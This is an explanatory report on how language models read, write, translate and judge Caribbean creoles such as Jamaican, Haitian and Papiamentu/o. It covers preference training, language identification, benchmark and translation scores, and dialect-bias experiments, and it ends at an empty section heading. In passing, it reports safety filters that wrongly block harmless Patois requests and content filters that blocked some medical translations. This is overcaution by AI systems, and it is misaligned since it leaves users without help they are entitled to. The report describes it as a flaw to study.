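# Whose preferences aligned language models follow in Caribbean creole-speaking communities

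## Caribbean creoles and how language models are trained on preferences

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers add another stage of training. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the chatbot learns to respond more like the ones they picked. These choices affect which requests it fulfils or declines, how it talks and what advice it gives.

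Roughly 20 million people speak a Caribbean creole as their first language. When one of them writes to a chatbot in Jamaican or Haitian Creole, the answer reflects comparisons that other people may have made about other conversations in another language. How much this matters depends partly on what kind of language a creole is and partly on how the training works.

### The languages

A creole is a full language that arose from contact between speakers of several languages, in the Caribbean mostly under colonial slavery. In the usual account, adults without a common language first improvise a reduced contact language, called a pidgin. *On Language Models for Creoles* (Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) describes the pidgin becoming a creole when their children learn it as their native language. Linguists still argue about whether creoles are a distinct type of language or an ordinary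 stage of language change.

*SERENGETI* (2022) notes that such contact typically happened in the presence of one dominant language. That language, which linguists call the lexifier, usually supplied most of the vocabulary. The grammar has other sources. Haitian and Jamaican took their words largely from older forms of French and English, respectively, but *Kreyòl-MT* (Shurtz, Dabre and colleagues, 2024), a collection of translated creole text, places the structure of both closer to West African languages of the Gbe, Kwa and Igboid groups.

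| Language | Lexifier | First-language speakers | Official status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haitian Creole | French | 13,000,000 | Official in Haiti, with French |
| Guadeloupean Creole | French | 580,000 | None |
| Martinican Creole | French | 520,000 | None |
| Papiamentu/o (Aruba, Curaçao, Bonaire) | Portuguese, with much Spanish | 350,000 | Official on all three islands |
| Jamaican (Patois) | English | 3,100,000 | None |
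| Trinidadian Creole | English | 1,000,000 | None |
| Guyanese Creole (Creolese) | English | 720,000 | None |
| Sranan Tongo (Suriname) | English | 520,000 | None |

The speaker counts come from Shurtz and colleagues, who took them from the reference work Ethnologue. They appear to include emigrants, since the figures for Guadeloupe and Martinique exceed the islands' populations. The table differs from *Kreyòl-MT* in not marking Guyanese Creole (Creolese) as official. *GuyLingo* (Clarke, Daynauth and colleagues, 2024), which presents a corpus built partly at the University of Guyana, states that English is the country's sole official language, although Creolese is the mother tongue of most Guyanese.

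Jamaica has the same arrangement, and it caused a dispute in May 2026 when the Speaker stopped the opposition politician Nekeisha Burchell after she began a speech in parliament in Patois. Standing Order 6 requires the House to debate in English, even though Patois is the native language of most Jamaicans, according to The World's *Use of Patois in Jamaica's parliament reignites debate about colonial legacy* (2026). The Jamaica Gleaner's editorial *New front in Patois debate* (2026) argued that by excluding Patois, the Speaker had implied that it is a separate language and not the "broken" English its detractors call it. According to the same editorial, about one-third of pupils finish primary school functionally illiterate in English. Switching to English to get a better answer from a chatbot would not help these pupils much.

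Official status also affects spelling. Haitian Creole has an official alphabet and a language academy. Papiamentu/o has two official spellings, which is why its name has two endings. Curaçao adopted a spelling based on sound in 1976, which Bonaire also uses, and Aruba adopted one closer to the words' origins in 1977. Armstrong, Hewitt and Manning (2022) report that none of the proposed writing systems for Jamaican has come into wide use. People spell by ear, so in *JamPatoisNLI*, their set of Jamaican sentence pairs for testing models, "I want" appears as both "Me wah" and "Mi waa".

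Guyanese Creole is written both phonemically and in spellings based on English. Linguists have a phonemic system for it, Cave-GLU, in which each sound has one spelling. *GuyLingo* contains text in that system, such as "It luk laik nof ting cheenj op" (so many things feel like they have changed). It also contains the saying "When me lef' han' 'cratch me, money a-come", where the apostrophes mark letters that English would have and Guyanese Creole lacks. A reader who knows only English will probably take the first line for a foreign language and the second for clipped English. Even where a creole has an official alphabet, people do not always follow it when they text. Lent and colleagues mention unstandardised spelling as an obstacle to collecting Haitian Creole data too.

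### The continuum and code-switching

In Jamaica and Guyana, no sharp line separates the creole from English. Linguists call this range a creole continuum. It runs from the basilect, the form furthest from English, through the intermediate mesolect to the acrolect, the local standard. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the continuum with three versions of one sentence.

| Version | Position |
| --- | --- |
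| Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi. | Basilect |
| Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi. | Mesolect |
| I'm eating the food that they gave me. | Acrolect |

The mesolect version differs from the basilect version in only two words, with *eat* replacing *nyam* and *food* replacing *bickle*. The grammar is the same in both: *a* before the verb marks an action in progress, *weh* introduces the relative clause, and *gi* refers to the past without a past-tense ending. Only the acrolect version replaces these features with English grammar. A program that relies on vocabulary will therefore place the mesolect sentence close to English, although its structure is Jamaican throughout.

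Speakers move along this range according to the setting. Burchell (2026), in *Permission to chat*, her own account of the affair, describes Jamaicans as learning and doing official business in English while they laugh, worship and argue in Jamaican. A creole also seems more likely to drift towards its lexifier where people still use the lexifier. Lent and colleagues cite a comparison of two related English-lexifier creoles in Africa, which found that Krio has moved towards English, also used in Sierra Leone, while Pichi, spoken alongside Spanish in Equatorial Guinea, has moved towards neither language. By that reasoning, Papiamentu/o should drift towards its lexifier less than Jamaican does, because the other official language of its islands is Dutch, not Portuguese.

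Code-switching means using two or more languages in one exchange. It normally requires a speaker who knows two languages, whereas creole speakers learned theirs as one language, even though a sentence may contain words from several. Code-switching also differs from movement along the continuum, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

A user can switch languages between messages, asking one question in Patois and the next in English. Burchell made a similar switch in her speech. Languagehat's *No Jamaican in Jamaican Parliament* quotes her opening words, "Madam speaka, mi git up dis afta noon", from the Guardian's report. After the interruption, she continued in English. Language Log's *Jamaican Creole is not English?* mentions a video in which the change is easy to hear.

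The switch between English and creole can also fall within a message. A sentence in *JamPatoisNLI* reads "I decided that Christmas haffi ketch me inna good mood!" It starts in standard English and turns Jamaican at *haffi* (must). Someone else might call the whole sentence mesolectal (intermediate between the creole and standard English) and deny that anything switched. With English-lexifier creoles, it is often unclear which reading is right, which is a problem for any system that must give each message one language label.

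### Faulty English or a separate language

Many systems do need such a label. Developers use language identifiers, programs that name the language of a text, to sort web pages for training, among other things. Lent and colleagues ran one on single sentences from three creoles. It gave English 88 per cent for a sentence of Singlish, the English-lexifier creole of Singapore, and 87 per cent for one in Nigerian Pidgin. For a Haitian Creole sentence, it gave French only 3.5 per cent, and across the larger sample it often identified Haitian Creole correctly. Three sentences can only illustrate the contrast, but spelling is an obvious explanation. Haitian *lekol* comes from French *l'école*, but a program that compares letters would find little resemblance, whereas the English-lexifier creoles can keep English spellings such as *food*.

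Arithmetic makes things worse for the rarer language. An identifier combines how well a text fits a language with how common that language is:

P(language | text) ∝ P(text | language) × P(language)

*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which English makes up 40 per cent of all text, a rare language makes up one millionth, and a certain sentence is a hundred times more probable in the rare language (10⁻² against 10⁻⁴). Multiplying each language's share of text by the sentence's probability gives 4 × 10⁻⁵ for English and 10⁻⁸ for the rare language, so the sentence is 4,000 times more likely to be English. In a chat group where the two languages are equally common, the same sentence would be a hundred times more likely to be in the rare language. Developers can weight rare languages more heavily, but over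 100 billion web pages, even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent produces 10 million wrongly labelled pages, against perhaps 10,000 genuine ones.

A language identifier cannot recognize a language it has no label for. Dent and colleagues describe this problem for Louisiana Creole, a French-lexifier creole of the United States that automatic translation on social media frequently misidentifies as French. Having French as a lexifier therefore does not guarantee that a creole will be treated as a separate language. In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) observe that Haitian Creole has a robust presence online and in the standard tests. In contrast, one recent filtering of the web found only 100 pages in Lesser Antillean Creole, the group that includes Guadeloupean and Martinican, despite its lively online communities. Haitian Creole and Papiamentu/o are treated as separate languages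 because they have official use and a body of text, as well as because they are distant from English.

The amount of text available differs enormously between creoles. Shurtz and colleagues gathered 6.0 million Haitian Creole sentences with translations and 5.4 million in Papiamentu/o, but only 28,713 in Jamaican and 258 in Guyanese Creole. *GuyLingo* has since brought together 2,373 Guyanese sentences. Shurtz and colleagues' totals amount to about 15 sentences for every speaker of Papiamentu/o and one for every hundred or so speakers of Jamaican. Most of the text behind the larger figures came from an existing collection that the team found to be of poor quality. Without it, they had about 450,000 sentence pairs for training across all their languages. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) tested several small to medium-sized models, and most could not write more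 than a few coherent sentences of Haitian Creole in a row, including some that reportedly cover the language.

The two groups face different risks. A model trained on little Haitian Creole or Papiamentu/o may misunderstand the language or write it badly, as it may with any small language. A model trained on vast amounts of English can usually recognize parts of Jamaican, which helps it guess the meaning but also invites the wrong analysis. The word *a* looks like the English article, *gi* looks like a typing error, and the whole message looks like poorly written English. Designers can build the same view into their systems. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) set out to make a question-answering system fairer to dialect speakers, but its instructions to the model list Jamaican Patois under Jamaican English, with "simplified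 tense markers and verb forms".

### From web text to chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Developers first filter that text. *AboutMe* (2024) describes two common steps, language identification and the removal of pages that look low in quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), a public collection covering a very large number of languages, files its text by standard language codes, so a page of Jamaican that the identifier mistakes for English is not filed as Jamaican. Some quality filters score a page by its likeness to Wikipedia, and others have a language model rate it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined how 16 filters handle African American English. Jamaican spelled by ear does not look much like Wikipedia either, so the same filters may well discard it, but this is an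 inference.

A pretrained model continues text; it does not reliably answer questions. Developers next train it on examples of good answers and then collect preference data: a request, two responses to it, and a record of which response the judge preferred. From these records they train a reward model, which gives any response a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

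P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If one leads by 1 point, judges should pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, about 95 per cent. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The reward model learns a single scale that places the responses judges tended to choose above those they tended to reject.

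The formula has no term for who was judging. If 90 of 100 judges prefer response a and the other ten, the only Jamaicans, prefer b, the best-fitting gap is about 2.2 points in favour of a. The gap would be the same if all 100 judges shared one outlook and each chose a nine times in ten, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the votes for b reflect a minority's own view or noise.

In the next stage the chatbot writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. A wrongly placed preference therefore becomes part of the chatbot's behaviour at this stage. In the example, the chatbot learns to give response a to everyone. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the chatbot directly to the comparisons, using the same formula, and many have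 a model do part of the judging according to written principles. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked, which doesn't require anyone's opinion.

A finished chatbot often has a safety filter, a separate classifier that flags or blocks harmful requests or responses. The filter has its own training data, typically texts with labels such as harmful and harmless. A user whose request fails may not know whether the chatbot declined it or the filter blocked it, but the fix differs, because better preference data will not repair a filter that misclassifies Patois. Both components can produce wrongful refusals, which means declining or blocking a harmless request, and missed harms, which means answering or passing a request that the system should have declined.

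### Whose preferences, in which language

Asking whose preferences a chatbot follows raises three separate questions: who supplied the judgments it was trained on, what language the judged conversations were in, and whether the behaviour it learned carries over to other language varieties.

A company could hire a hundred Jamaicans to compare English responses to English requests, but none of their judgments would cover responses in Patois or requests that a model might mistake for bad English. It could also translate an American dataset into Haitian Creole and keep the original choices, but the preferences would still be those of Americans.

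Carry-over is the least visible of the three. A reward model scores a response together with the request, so it could in principle learn that a good reply to a Jamaican message differs from a good reply to the same message in English, but only from comparisons that include Jamaican messages. Without them, its scores for Jamaican are extrapolated, mostly from English, and may be sensible or quite wrong. A language model may also have learned habits such as declining to help with a crime almost entirely from English examples, in which case its behavior in Jamaican is extrapolated too.

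A judge comparing replies to a message in Patois may have to decide whether the better reply is in Patois, in English or in a variety between them on the creole continuum. Burchell describes the two languages as having different uses, so the same person might reasonably want English for a letter to the bank and Patois for a joke.

### Direct evidence and comparable varieties

Direct evidence about Caribbean creoles, meaning findings from their text, speech or speakers, is scarce, so many conclusions must be inferred from studies of comparable varieties, either stigmatised dialects or low-resource languages. Studies of African American English and Singlish are useful for understanding the risk that a model mistakes a creole message for faulty English. African languages with little digital text are a closer match for Haitian Creole, where the main problem is a lack of data. A result from one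 group may tell us little about the other.

*CamSpokenNLI* (2026) ran the largest of three versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on 114 recordings of Cameroon Pidgin, which has English as its lexifier. Whisper labelled 93 of them Yoruba or Swahili and only 9 English, although Lent and colleagues' written examples would lead one to expect a recogniser to take an English-lexifier creole for English. Sound apparently gives a program different clues from spelling, so findings about typed Patois may not hold for voice messages.

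*Not Safe for All* (2026) is a borderline case. It audits the safety systems of image generators with prompts in several dialects, including one it calls Jamaican English and describes as a creole. A language model translated the prompts but refused to translate some, which left fewer prompts, especially in the most graphic categories. The results apply to Jamaican as a model writes it, which is closer to direct evidence than anything from Singapore, but a person in Kingston might phrase the same requests quite differently.

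## How well models understand and write Caribbean creoles

A chatbot that misreads a message cannot follow the wishes of the person who sent it. The direct evidence on how well models read and write Caribbean creoles comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, and most of it concerns models that developers have since replaced. A brief search found no published scores in Haitian Creole, Papiamentu/o or Jamaican for the most capable models of 2026, though it did not cover the developers' own system cards. Those models do far better at most other tasks than the ones tested below, so the older scores probably understate the quality a Jamaican user gets today, but only rerunning the tests would show by how much.

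### Jamaican sentence pairs

*JamPatoisNLI*, by Armstrong and colleagues, was the first test of natural language inference in a creole. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The set has 650 pairs. About 97 per cent of the first sentences came from Twitter, and Armstrong, a native speaker, wrote the second sentence of each pair, imitating the spelling of the first. Two other fluent speakers labelled 100 pairs, and both agreed with Armstrong's label on 89.

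The team tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are tiny by today's standards and cannot hold a conversation. All had first learned the task from English sentence pairs. The best one, a RoBERTa model trained only on English, got 67.5 per cent of the 200 test pairs right before training on any Jamaican examples, and 76.5 per cent after training on 250. Always giving the most common label would score 33.5 per cent. With only 200 test pairs, a score near 76 per cent has a margin of error of about six points either way.

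Training on English evidently helped. Before any Jamaican training, the multilingual version of RoBERTa scored only 56 per cent. On a similar test in indigenous languages of the Americas, which are not closely related to English, the best model averaged 49 per cent after the same amount of training, although that test may be harder.

Similarity to English can also mislead a model. In one pair of Jamaican sentences, the first reads "Any day mi master LumaFusion, mi lef my work", which means that the speaker will quit after mastering a piece of video software. The second restates this with *mi a quit mi job*, yet three separately trained copies of a BERT model all classified the pair as a contradiction. Armstrong and colleagues changed the sentences into English step by step. Replacing *mi* with *I* made no difference, but replacing the verbs with *leaving* and *quitting* corrected all three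 answers. The models may have treated *lef* as the English past tense *left*. The team tried this on six misread pairs, and in five of them the models gave the right answer before the text was fully English. Six hand-picked pairs can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a model can recognize nearly every word of a Jamaican sentence and still get its meaning wrong.

*CreoleVal* (Lent, Tatariya and colleagues, 2023) extended testing to eight tasks and up to 28 creoles around the world. It added new test sets for reading comprehension (answering questions about a passage) and relation classification (naming the connection between two things in a sentence, such as a person and a birthplace). The baseline models were not trained on the tasks in the creoles, so the results show how far knowledge of other languages carried over in the models of 2023.

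### Standard tests rewritten as Jamaican

Evidence on chatbots begins with *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite 12 well-known English-language tests in five dialects. One is what the team calls Jamaican English, which it places in the middle of the creole continuum. The team gave GPT-4o three example translations per dialect and discarded rewrites that stayed too close to the original. Native speakers rated a sample of the rest highly for fluency and faithfulness.

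The table gives the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-v3, a Chinese model, when it reasoned step by step. The last column is for Chicano English, a variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the United States.

| Test | Standard English | Jamaican version | Chicano English version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 97.4 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
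| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.2 | 80.9 | 77.2 |
| Formal logic (FOLIO) | 74.5 | 65.2 | 62.9 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 88.5 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 74.4 | 86.9 | 85.8 |

The fall on the pronoun test is hard to attribute to Jamaican itself, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, also dropped, from 88 per cent to 67. DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse in Chicano English than in Jamaican on mathematics, logic and pronouns, even though Chicano English is much closer to standard English. It also wrote better programs from instructions in either dialect than from the originals. A likelier explanation is that the rewriting damaged some items, since a pronoun puzzle can depend on a single word, or that the filter kept an unusual selection. The two reading tests, where DeepSeek-v3 lost only two or three points, are probably a better guide to how it handled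 this sort of Jamaican, but even they cover only Jamaican as GPT-4o wrote and spelled it.

### Translation into and out of creoles

Translation has the most evidence. Researchers usually score a system by comparing its output with a human translation. BLEU, the older measure, counts the runs of one to four words that the two share. chrF++ counts shared runs of one to six characters, plus single words and pairs of words. Both go from 0 to 100. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, call a system usable if it scores above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passes only one threshold. These rules of thumb help in reading the scores below.

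| Direction | System | BLEU | chrF++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papiamentu/o to English | Kreyòl-MT | 54.2 | 67.8 |
| English to Papiamentu/o | Kreyòl-MT | 41.1 | 59.3 |
| Martinican to French | Kreyòl-MT | 28.3 | 50.4 |
| French to Martinican | Kreyòl-MT | 26.5 | 48.7 |
| Guyanese to English | GPT-4 | 30.2 | 51.6 |
| English to Guyanese | GPT-4 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| English to Guyanese | BART-large, trained on Guyanese | 12.1 | 33.2 |

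The *Kreyòl-MT* translation model, which the same team trained on the collection of that name, covers 41 creoles and related languages. Its scores here come from *Findings of the First Shared Task for Creole Language Machine Translation* (Robinson, Bizon Monroc and colleagues, 2025). A shared task is a public contest on a common test, and this one took place at WMT, the main yearly conference on machine translation. The Guyanese scores are from Clarke and colleagues, who used a measure like chrF++ except that it ignores whole words.

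Five teams took part in the 2025 contest, and none submitted a system for Haitian Creole, Jamaican or Guyanese. The only entrant for Martinican retrained Kreyòl-MT on part of its own data and did no better than the original. Adding new text seems more promising. *JHU WMT 2025 CreoleMT System Description* (Robinson and colleagues, 2025) contributed 5,530 translated lines of Belizean Kriol, an English-lexifier creole, and 1,671 of French Guianese Creole. The paper reports that this increased the public supply for Belizean Kriol about 24-fold. Training Kreyòl-MT on the new lines raised its scores on held-out lines from the same sources by 3 to 33 chrF++ points.

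The first Papiamentu/o results were inflated because one team built on a version of Kreyòl-MT that had already been trained on some of the test sentences. That team's best system scored 84.0 chrF++ into English on the original test. When the organisers rebuilt the test without those sentences, the same system scored 63.1, lower than Kreyòl-MT itself, and its score into Papiamentu/o fell from 76.7 to 58.4. The rebuilt test may also be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The episode is still a good reason to be wary of any very high score in a language with so little text, because people collecting data for a small creole will probably all find the same few websites and books.

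Models do much worse on smaller French-lexifier creoles that they have not trained on. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models translated eight of these creoles, from the Caribbean region and the Indian Ocean, into English. The average BLEU score was 5.9 for M2M-100, a translation model, and 7.3 for Aya-23, a multilingual language model. On the scale Bansal and colleagues take from Google's documentation, anything under 10 is "almost useless".

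Bafna and colleagues then tried to use the resemblance to Haitian Creole, for which they had more text. "Today" is *jodi a* in Haitian, *jòrdi* in Louisiana Creole and *zordi* in Mauritian, and such differences follow patterns. The team altered the sounds, endings and small grammatical words of Haitian sentences to imitate unknown related languages, and trained the models on the result. This raised the averages to 8.6 and 10.8. In the three creoles for which they had word lists, they also tried replacing words in the input with Haitian ones before translating, which improved M2M-100 but made Aya-23 worse. Even with these gains, the translations lost most of the meaning.

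### Reading is easier than writing

GPT-4 got a BLEU score of 30 when it translated Guyanese into English and less than 2 in the other direction, even with examples in its instructions. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but this gap is too wide to dismiss. Spelling, discussed below, accounts for part of it, and the rest fits a general pattern. In *Omnilingual MT*, a Meta project that covers 1,600 languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report that existing models can often interpret a poorly supported language but cannot produce text that much resembles it. They estimate that their own models raise the number of languages understood sufficiently well from about 200 to more than 400.

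Poor writing in a creole matters for a chatbot because users see only what it writes. It may understand a request in Guyanese but answer in English, or in something a Guyanese reader finds comical. The models that did poorly in Haitian in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* had no such trouble with stories in English. Tests in which a model only picks an answer, such as *JamPatoisNLI*, cannot detect poor writing.

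### How a spelling difference lowers a score

A Jamaican translator might render "I want to cook" as *Mi waa cook*. Suppose a model produces *Me wah cook*. Both spellings of "I want" occur in *JamPatoisNLI*, they sound much alike, and the meaning is identical. To calculate chrF++, remove the spaces, which leaves nine characters on each side, and count what the two strings share:

| Unit | Shared | Share |
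| --- | --- | --- |
| Single characters | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| Runs of 2 characters | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Runs of 3 characters | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |
| Runs of 4 characters | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Runs of 5 characters | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Runs of 6 characters | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Words | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of words | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The average of the eight shares is 0.26, so a perfect translation scores 26 out of 100. Without a correction for short sentences, its BLEU score is 0, because it shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference. If another model writes *Mi nuh waa cook*, the negation *nuh* makes the sentence mean "I don't want to cook". But the sentence contains every word of the reference in the same spelling, so its chrF++ score is 67.

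A three-word sentence exaggerates the effect of spelling, but the effect persists in longer tests because a model that writes *me* for *mi* will tend to do so in every sentence. The Guyanese test was especially vulnerable because all 302 of its sentences use the phonemic Cave-GLU system, while the training sentences mix several ways of spelling. Clarke and colleagues name this mismatch as one cause of the low scores for translation into Guyanese. GPT-4 presumably wrote most of its Guyanese in spellings close to English, so we can't tell from a score of 1.6 how much of the failure was due to spelling rather than bad Guyanese.

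The best measurement of how spelling affects translation comes from Solomon Pijin, a comparable English-lexifier creole of the Pacific. Most of the Pijin text on the web comes from a religious site that uses the spellings *first* and *change*, where everyday Pijin has *fas* and *senis*. In *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission*, Merx, Thieberger and Vylomova (2026) used a language model to respell the training text without changing the words. This raised their translation model's score by 7.7 chrF++ points, more than any other change they tested on its own. They add that the gain in score may overstate the benefit to users.

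Papiamentu/o has the same difficulty because it has two official spellings. The language-labelling instructions in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) give each spelling its own label and use the Curaçao label for short messages that could be either. A translation in the Curaçao spelling would lose points against an Aruban reference, as happens with *mi* and *me*. Bansal and colleagues found that measures that compare meanings instead of letters do not adequately support many languages with little text, so asking speakers is the safer check for now.

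### What the test texts are about

Much of the available creole text is religious, because churches translate into languages that governments and publishers neglect. According to *Kreyòl-MT*, one Haitian Creole model trained mainly on religious text scored 68.0 BLEU on other religious text but 14.7 on Wikipedia-style text. A developer who saw only the first score would overestimate how well the model translates Haitian Creole in general.

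In the 2025 contest, the Papiamentu/o team added Bible translations, the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazine *Watchtower* and generated educational sentences to its training data. Its best system scored 67.6 on a character-based measure when translating into English, compared with 39.5 for Kreyòl-MT, on the team's own test set, which resembled these sources. Kreyòl-MT did better on the organisers' corrected test, so the better system depends on what people want translated.

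Other datasets are also skewed toward particular sources. Proverbs from a 1902 book make up 905 of the 2,373 Guyanese sentences, and a children's book about Covid-19 supplies another 322. The proverbs had no English translations, so Clarke and colleagues translated them with GPT-4, then checked the words but not the figurative meaning. Robinson's Belizean lines come from a textbook, and the French Guianese ones from the Bible and a collection of fables. *JamPatoisNLI* is closest to the way people type, but it consists of single sentences. None of these datasets contains common chatbot requests, such as a question about a rash or a dispute with a landlord, followed by a few corrections.

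Merx and colleagues show how much the type of text can matter in Tok Pisin, a creole of Papua New Guinea. An open translation model trailed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by 7.4 points of chrF++ on conversation but by only 2.5 on reflective prose. Adding about 10,000 lines of transcribed Tok Pisin speech to the training data, along with smaller amounts from two related creoles, raised their own model's score on translating speech transcripts into English from 36.1 to 53.9 and hardly changed its other scores. Gemini scored 51.9 when translating a broad set of texts into Tok Pisin and 41.0 on speech transcripts. If Caribbean creoles behave the same way, adding a few thousand lines of ordinary conversation to the training data would help more than adding another translation of the Gospels.

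### Speech

Many Jamaicans who rarely write Patois speak it all day, so a voice interface might suit them better than a text box. The available recordings are mostly songs. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) gathered 42.58 hours of Jamaican music in 5,110 hand-transcribed clips for *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*. They tested several sizes of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

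| Whisper model | 20 hours of training | 35 hours | 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Base | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Small | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Whisper Large, which the team did not train on Jamaican, had an error rate of 0.89. Its usual rate on standard English is about 0.05, presumably for speech without music. Even Whisper Tiny, about one-fiftieth the size, had a lower error rate than Whisper Large after training on 20 hours of Jamaican songs. Spelling probably also explains some of the difference. A recogniser that writes *me* where the transcriber wrote *mi* is counted as making an error, and when it is trained on the team's transcripts, it learns the transcribers' spellings as well as the sounds.

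From these results Madden and colleagues derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error rate from the number of parameters in the model, M, and the hours of training audio, D:

error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the audio cuts the error rate by 17 per cent (a factor of 2^(−0.269), or 0.83). Halving the error rate through audio alone would take about 13 times as much of it, or more than 500 hours. That estimate may be too high, because the formula applies the same proportional improvement to every model, and larger models seem to benefit more from extra audio. Going from 20 to 40 hours cut the errors of Whisper Tiny by 11 per cent and those of Whisper Medium by 25 per cent. All the measurements lie between 20 and 40 hours of music, so any projection to hundreds of hours, or from music to phone calls, is a guess.

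The 2026 edition of the creole contest invited teams to contribute speech recordings. A collection qualified if a speech recogniser trained on it could achieve a word error rate below 90 per cent (WMT, 2026). This low threshold indicates how little recorded creole speech is available.

### Getting the language label wrong

Some translations fail because the system misidentifies the language. Dent and colleagues describe an automatic translation feature that mistook a Louisiana Creole post for Bambara, a West African language, and produced "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa". Users could turn the feature off, but they could not change the label to Louisiana Creole because manual correction worked only for fully supported languages such as Haitian Creole and French. This left out speakers of the least supported creoles, who most need to correct the label.

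The 2026 contest also included language identification. WMT asked for systems that can give a text several plausible language labels and use clues such as its title, web address or location. A line that could be either Jamaican or English may be easy to label if it comes from a Kingston community page.

### Medical translation

According to Robinson and colleagues, the 2010 earthquake prompted the rapid development of translation systems for Haitian Creole. Bansal and colleagues tested current systems on sentences about the Covid-19 pandemic. About 100 of their English test sentences, taken from medical conversations, were originally part of an English–Haitian Creole dataset. But Haitian Creole is not among the 36 languages they tested, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well systems translate it.

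Google Translate had the best scores for most languages. Language models, including GPT-5.4 and smaller models from Google and Anthropic, were rarely the best choice for languages with little text. Translation into English was generally much better than translation out of it, so in a clinic an English-speaking doctor would understand the patient better than the patient would understand the doctor. Microsoft's translations from English got worse in almost every language between 2023 and 2025, though most recovered in 2026. A hospital that tested a service once could not rely on the result a year later. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some translations, so a patient could have received nothing even where the model had produced a translation.

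Similarity scores, including the translation scores in this section, do not measure how often errors would harm patients. In Haitian Creole, *Pa pran grenn sa a* means "Don't take this pill", and omitting *pa* turns it into an instruction to take the pill. As with *nuh* in Jamaican, this mistake would barely lower the score. To find the rate of dangerous errors, bilingual reviewers have to check translations of real instructions and grade each error by what it could lead a patient to do.

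### Understanding a preference and following it

*JamPatoisNLI* pairs "A dem fi get the money" (they are the ones who should get the money) with "Dem nuh deserve di money". A model that labels the pair a contradiction has understood what the first speaker thinks is fair. The label does not show whether the model would take that speaker's side in an argument about the money, or whose idea of fairness it would apply. Both depend on the preference comparisons used to train it, so a model could answer every item in the tests above correctly and still judge Jamaican disputes as an American would.

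If a chatbot gives a Jamaican user advice that other Jamaicans find wrong, researchers still need to check first whether it understood the message. It may have learned someone else's values, or it may have missed a word such as *nuh*. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking the model to restate each message before they compare its advice with what Jamaicans prefer. A reward model can also misread a message and score replies against a request the user never made.

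## Experiments that change the dialect and keep the meaning

A chatbot may respond differently to a message in Patois because of its topic, its level of detail or the Patois itself. Researchers can isolate the effect of the Patois by giving a model the same content in Patois and in another variety, then comparing the responses.

Linguists first tried this on people. In a matched-guise experiment, listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects, often from one person who speaks both, and rate how intelligent or honest the speaker seems. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method for language models. They put a text into an unfinished sentence about the person who wrote it and measured how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. Over n pairs of texts, the score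 for an adjective x is:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln( P(x after the dialect text) / P(x after the standard text) )

In an invented example, a model gives *lazy* a probability of 2 per cent after "Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi" and 1 per cent after "I'm eating the food that they gave me". The ratio is 2, so this pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A score of 0 would mean that the dialect made no difference on average.

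A fair test needs dialect text by native speakers, because an imitation may contain only the features that outsiders notice. The dialect and standard English versions also need the same content and about the same length. If the English version is longer and more polite, the model may be responding to those differences instead of the dialect. One version is nearly always a translation of the other, and someone who translates a tweet into standard English will usually fix the typing errors too. Some studies therefore compare the standard text with a copy full of random errors as a control.

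### ChatGPT's replies to Jamaican letters

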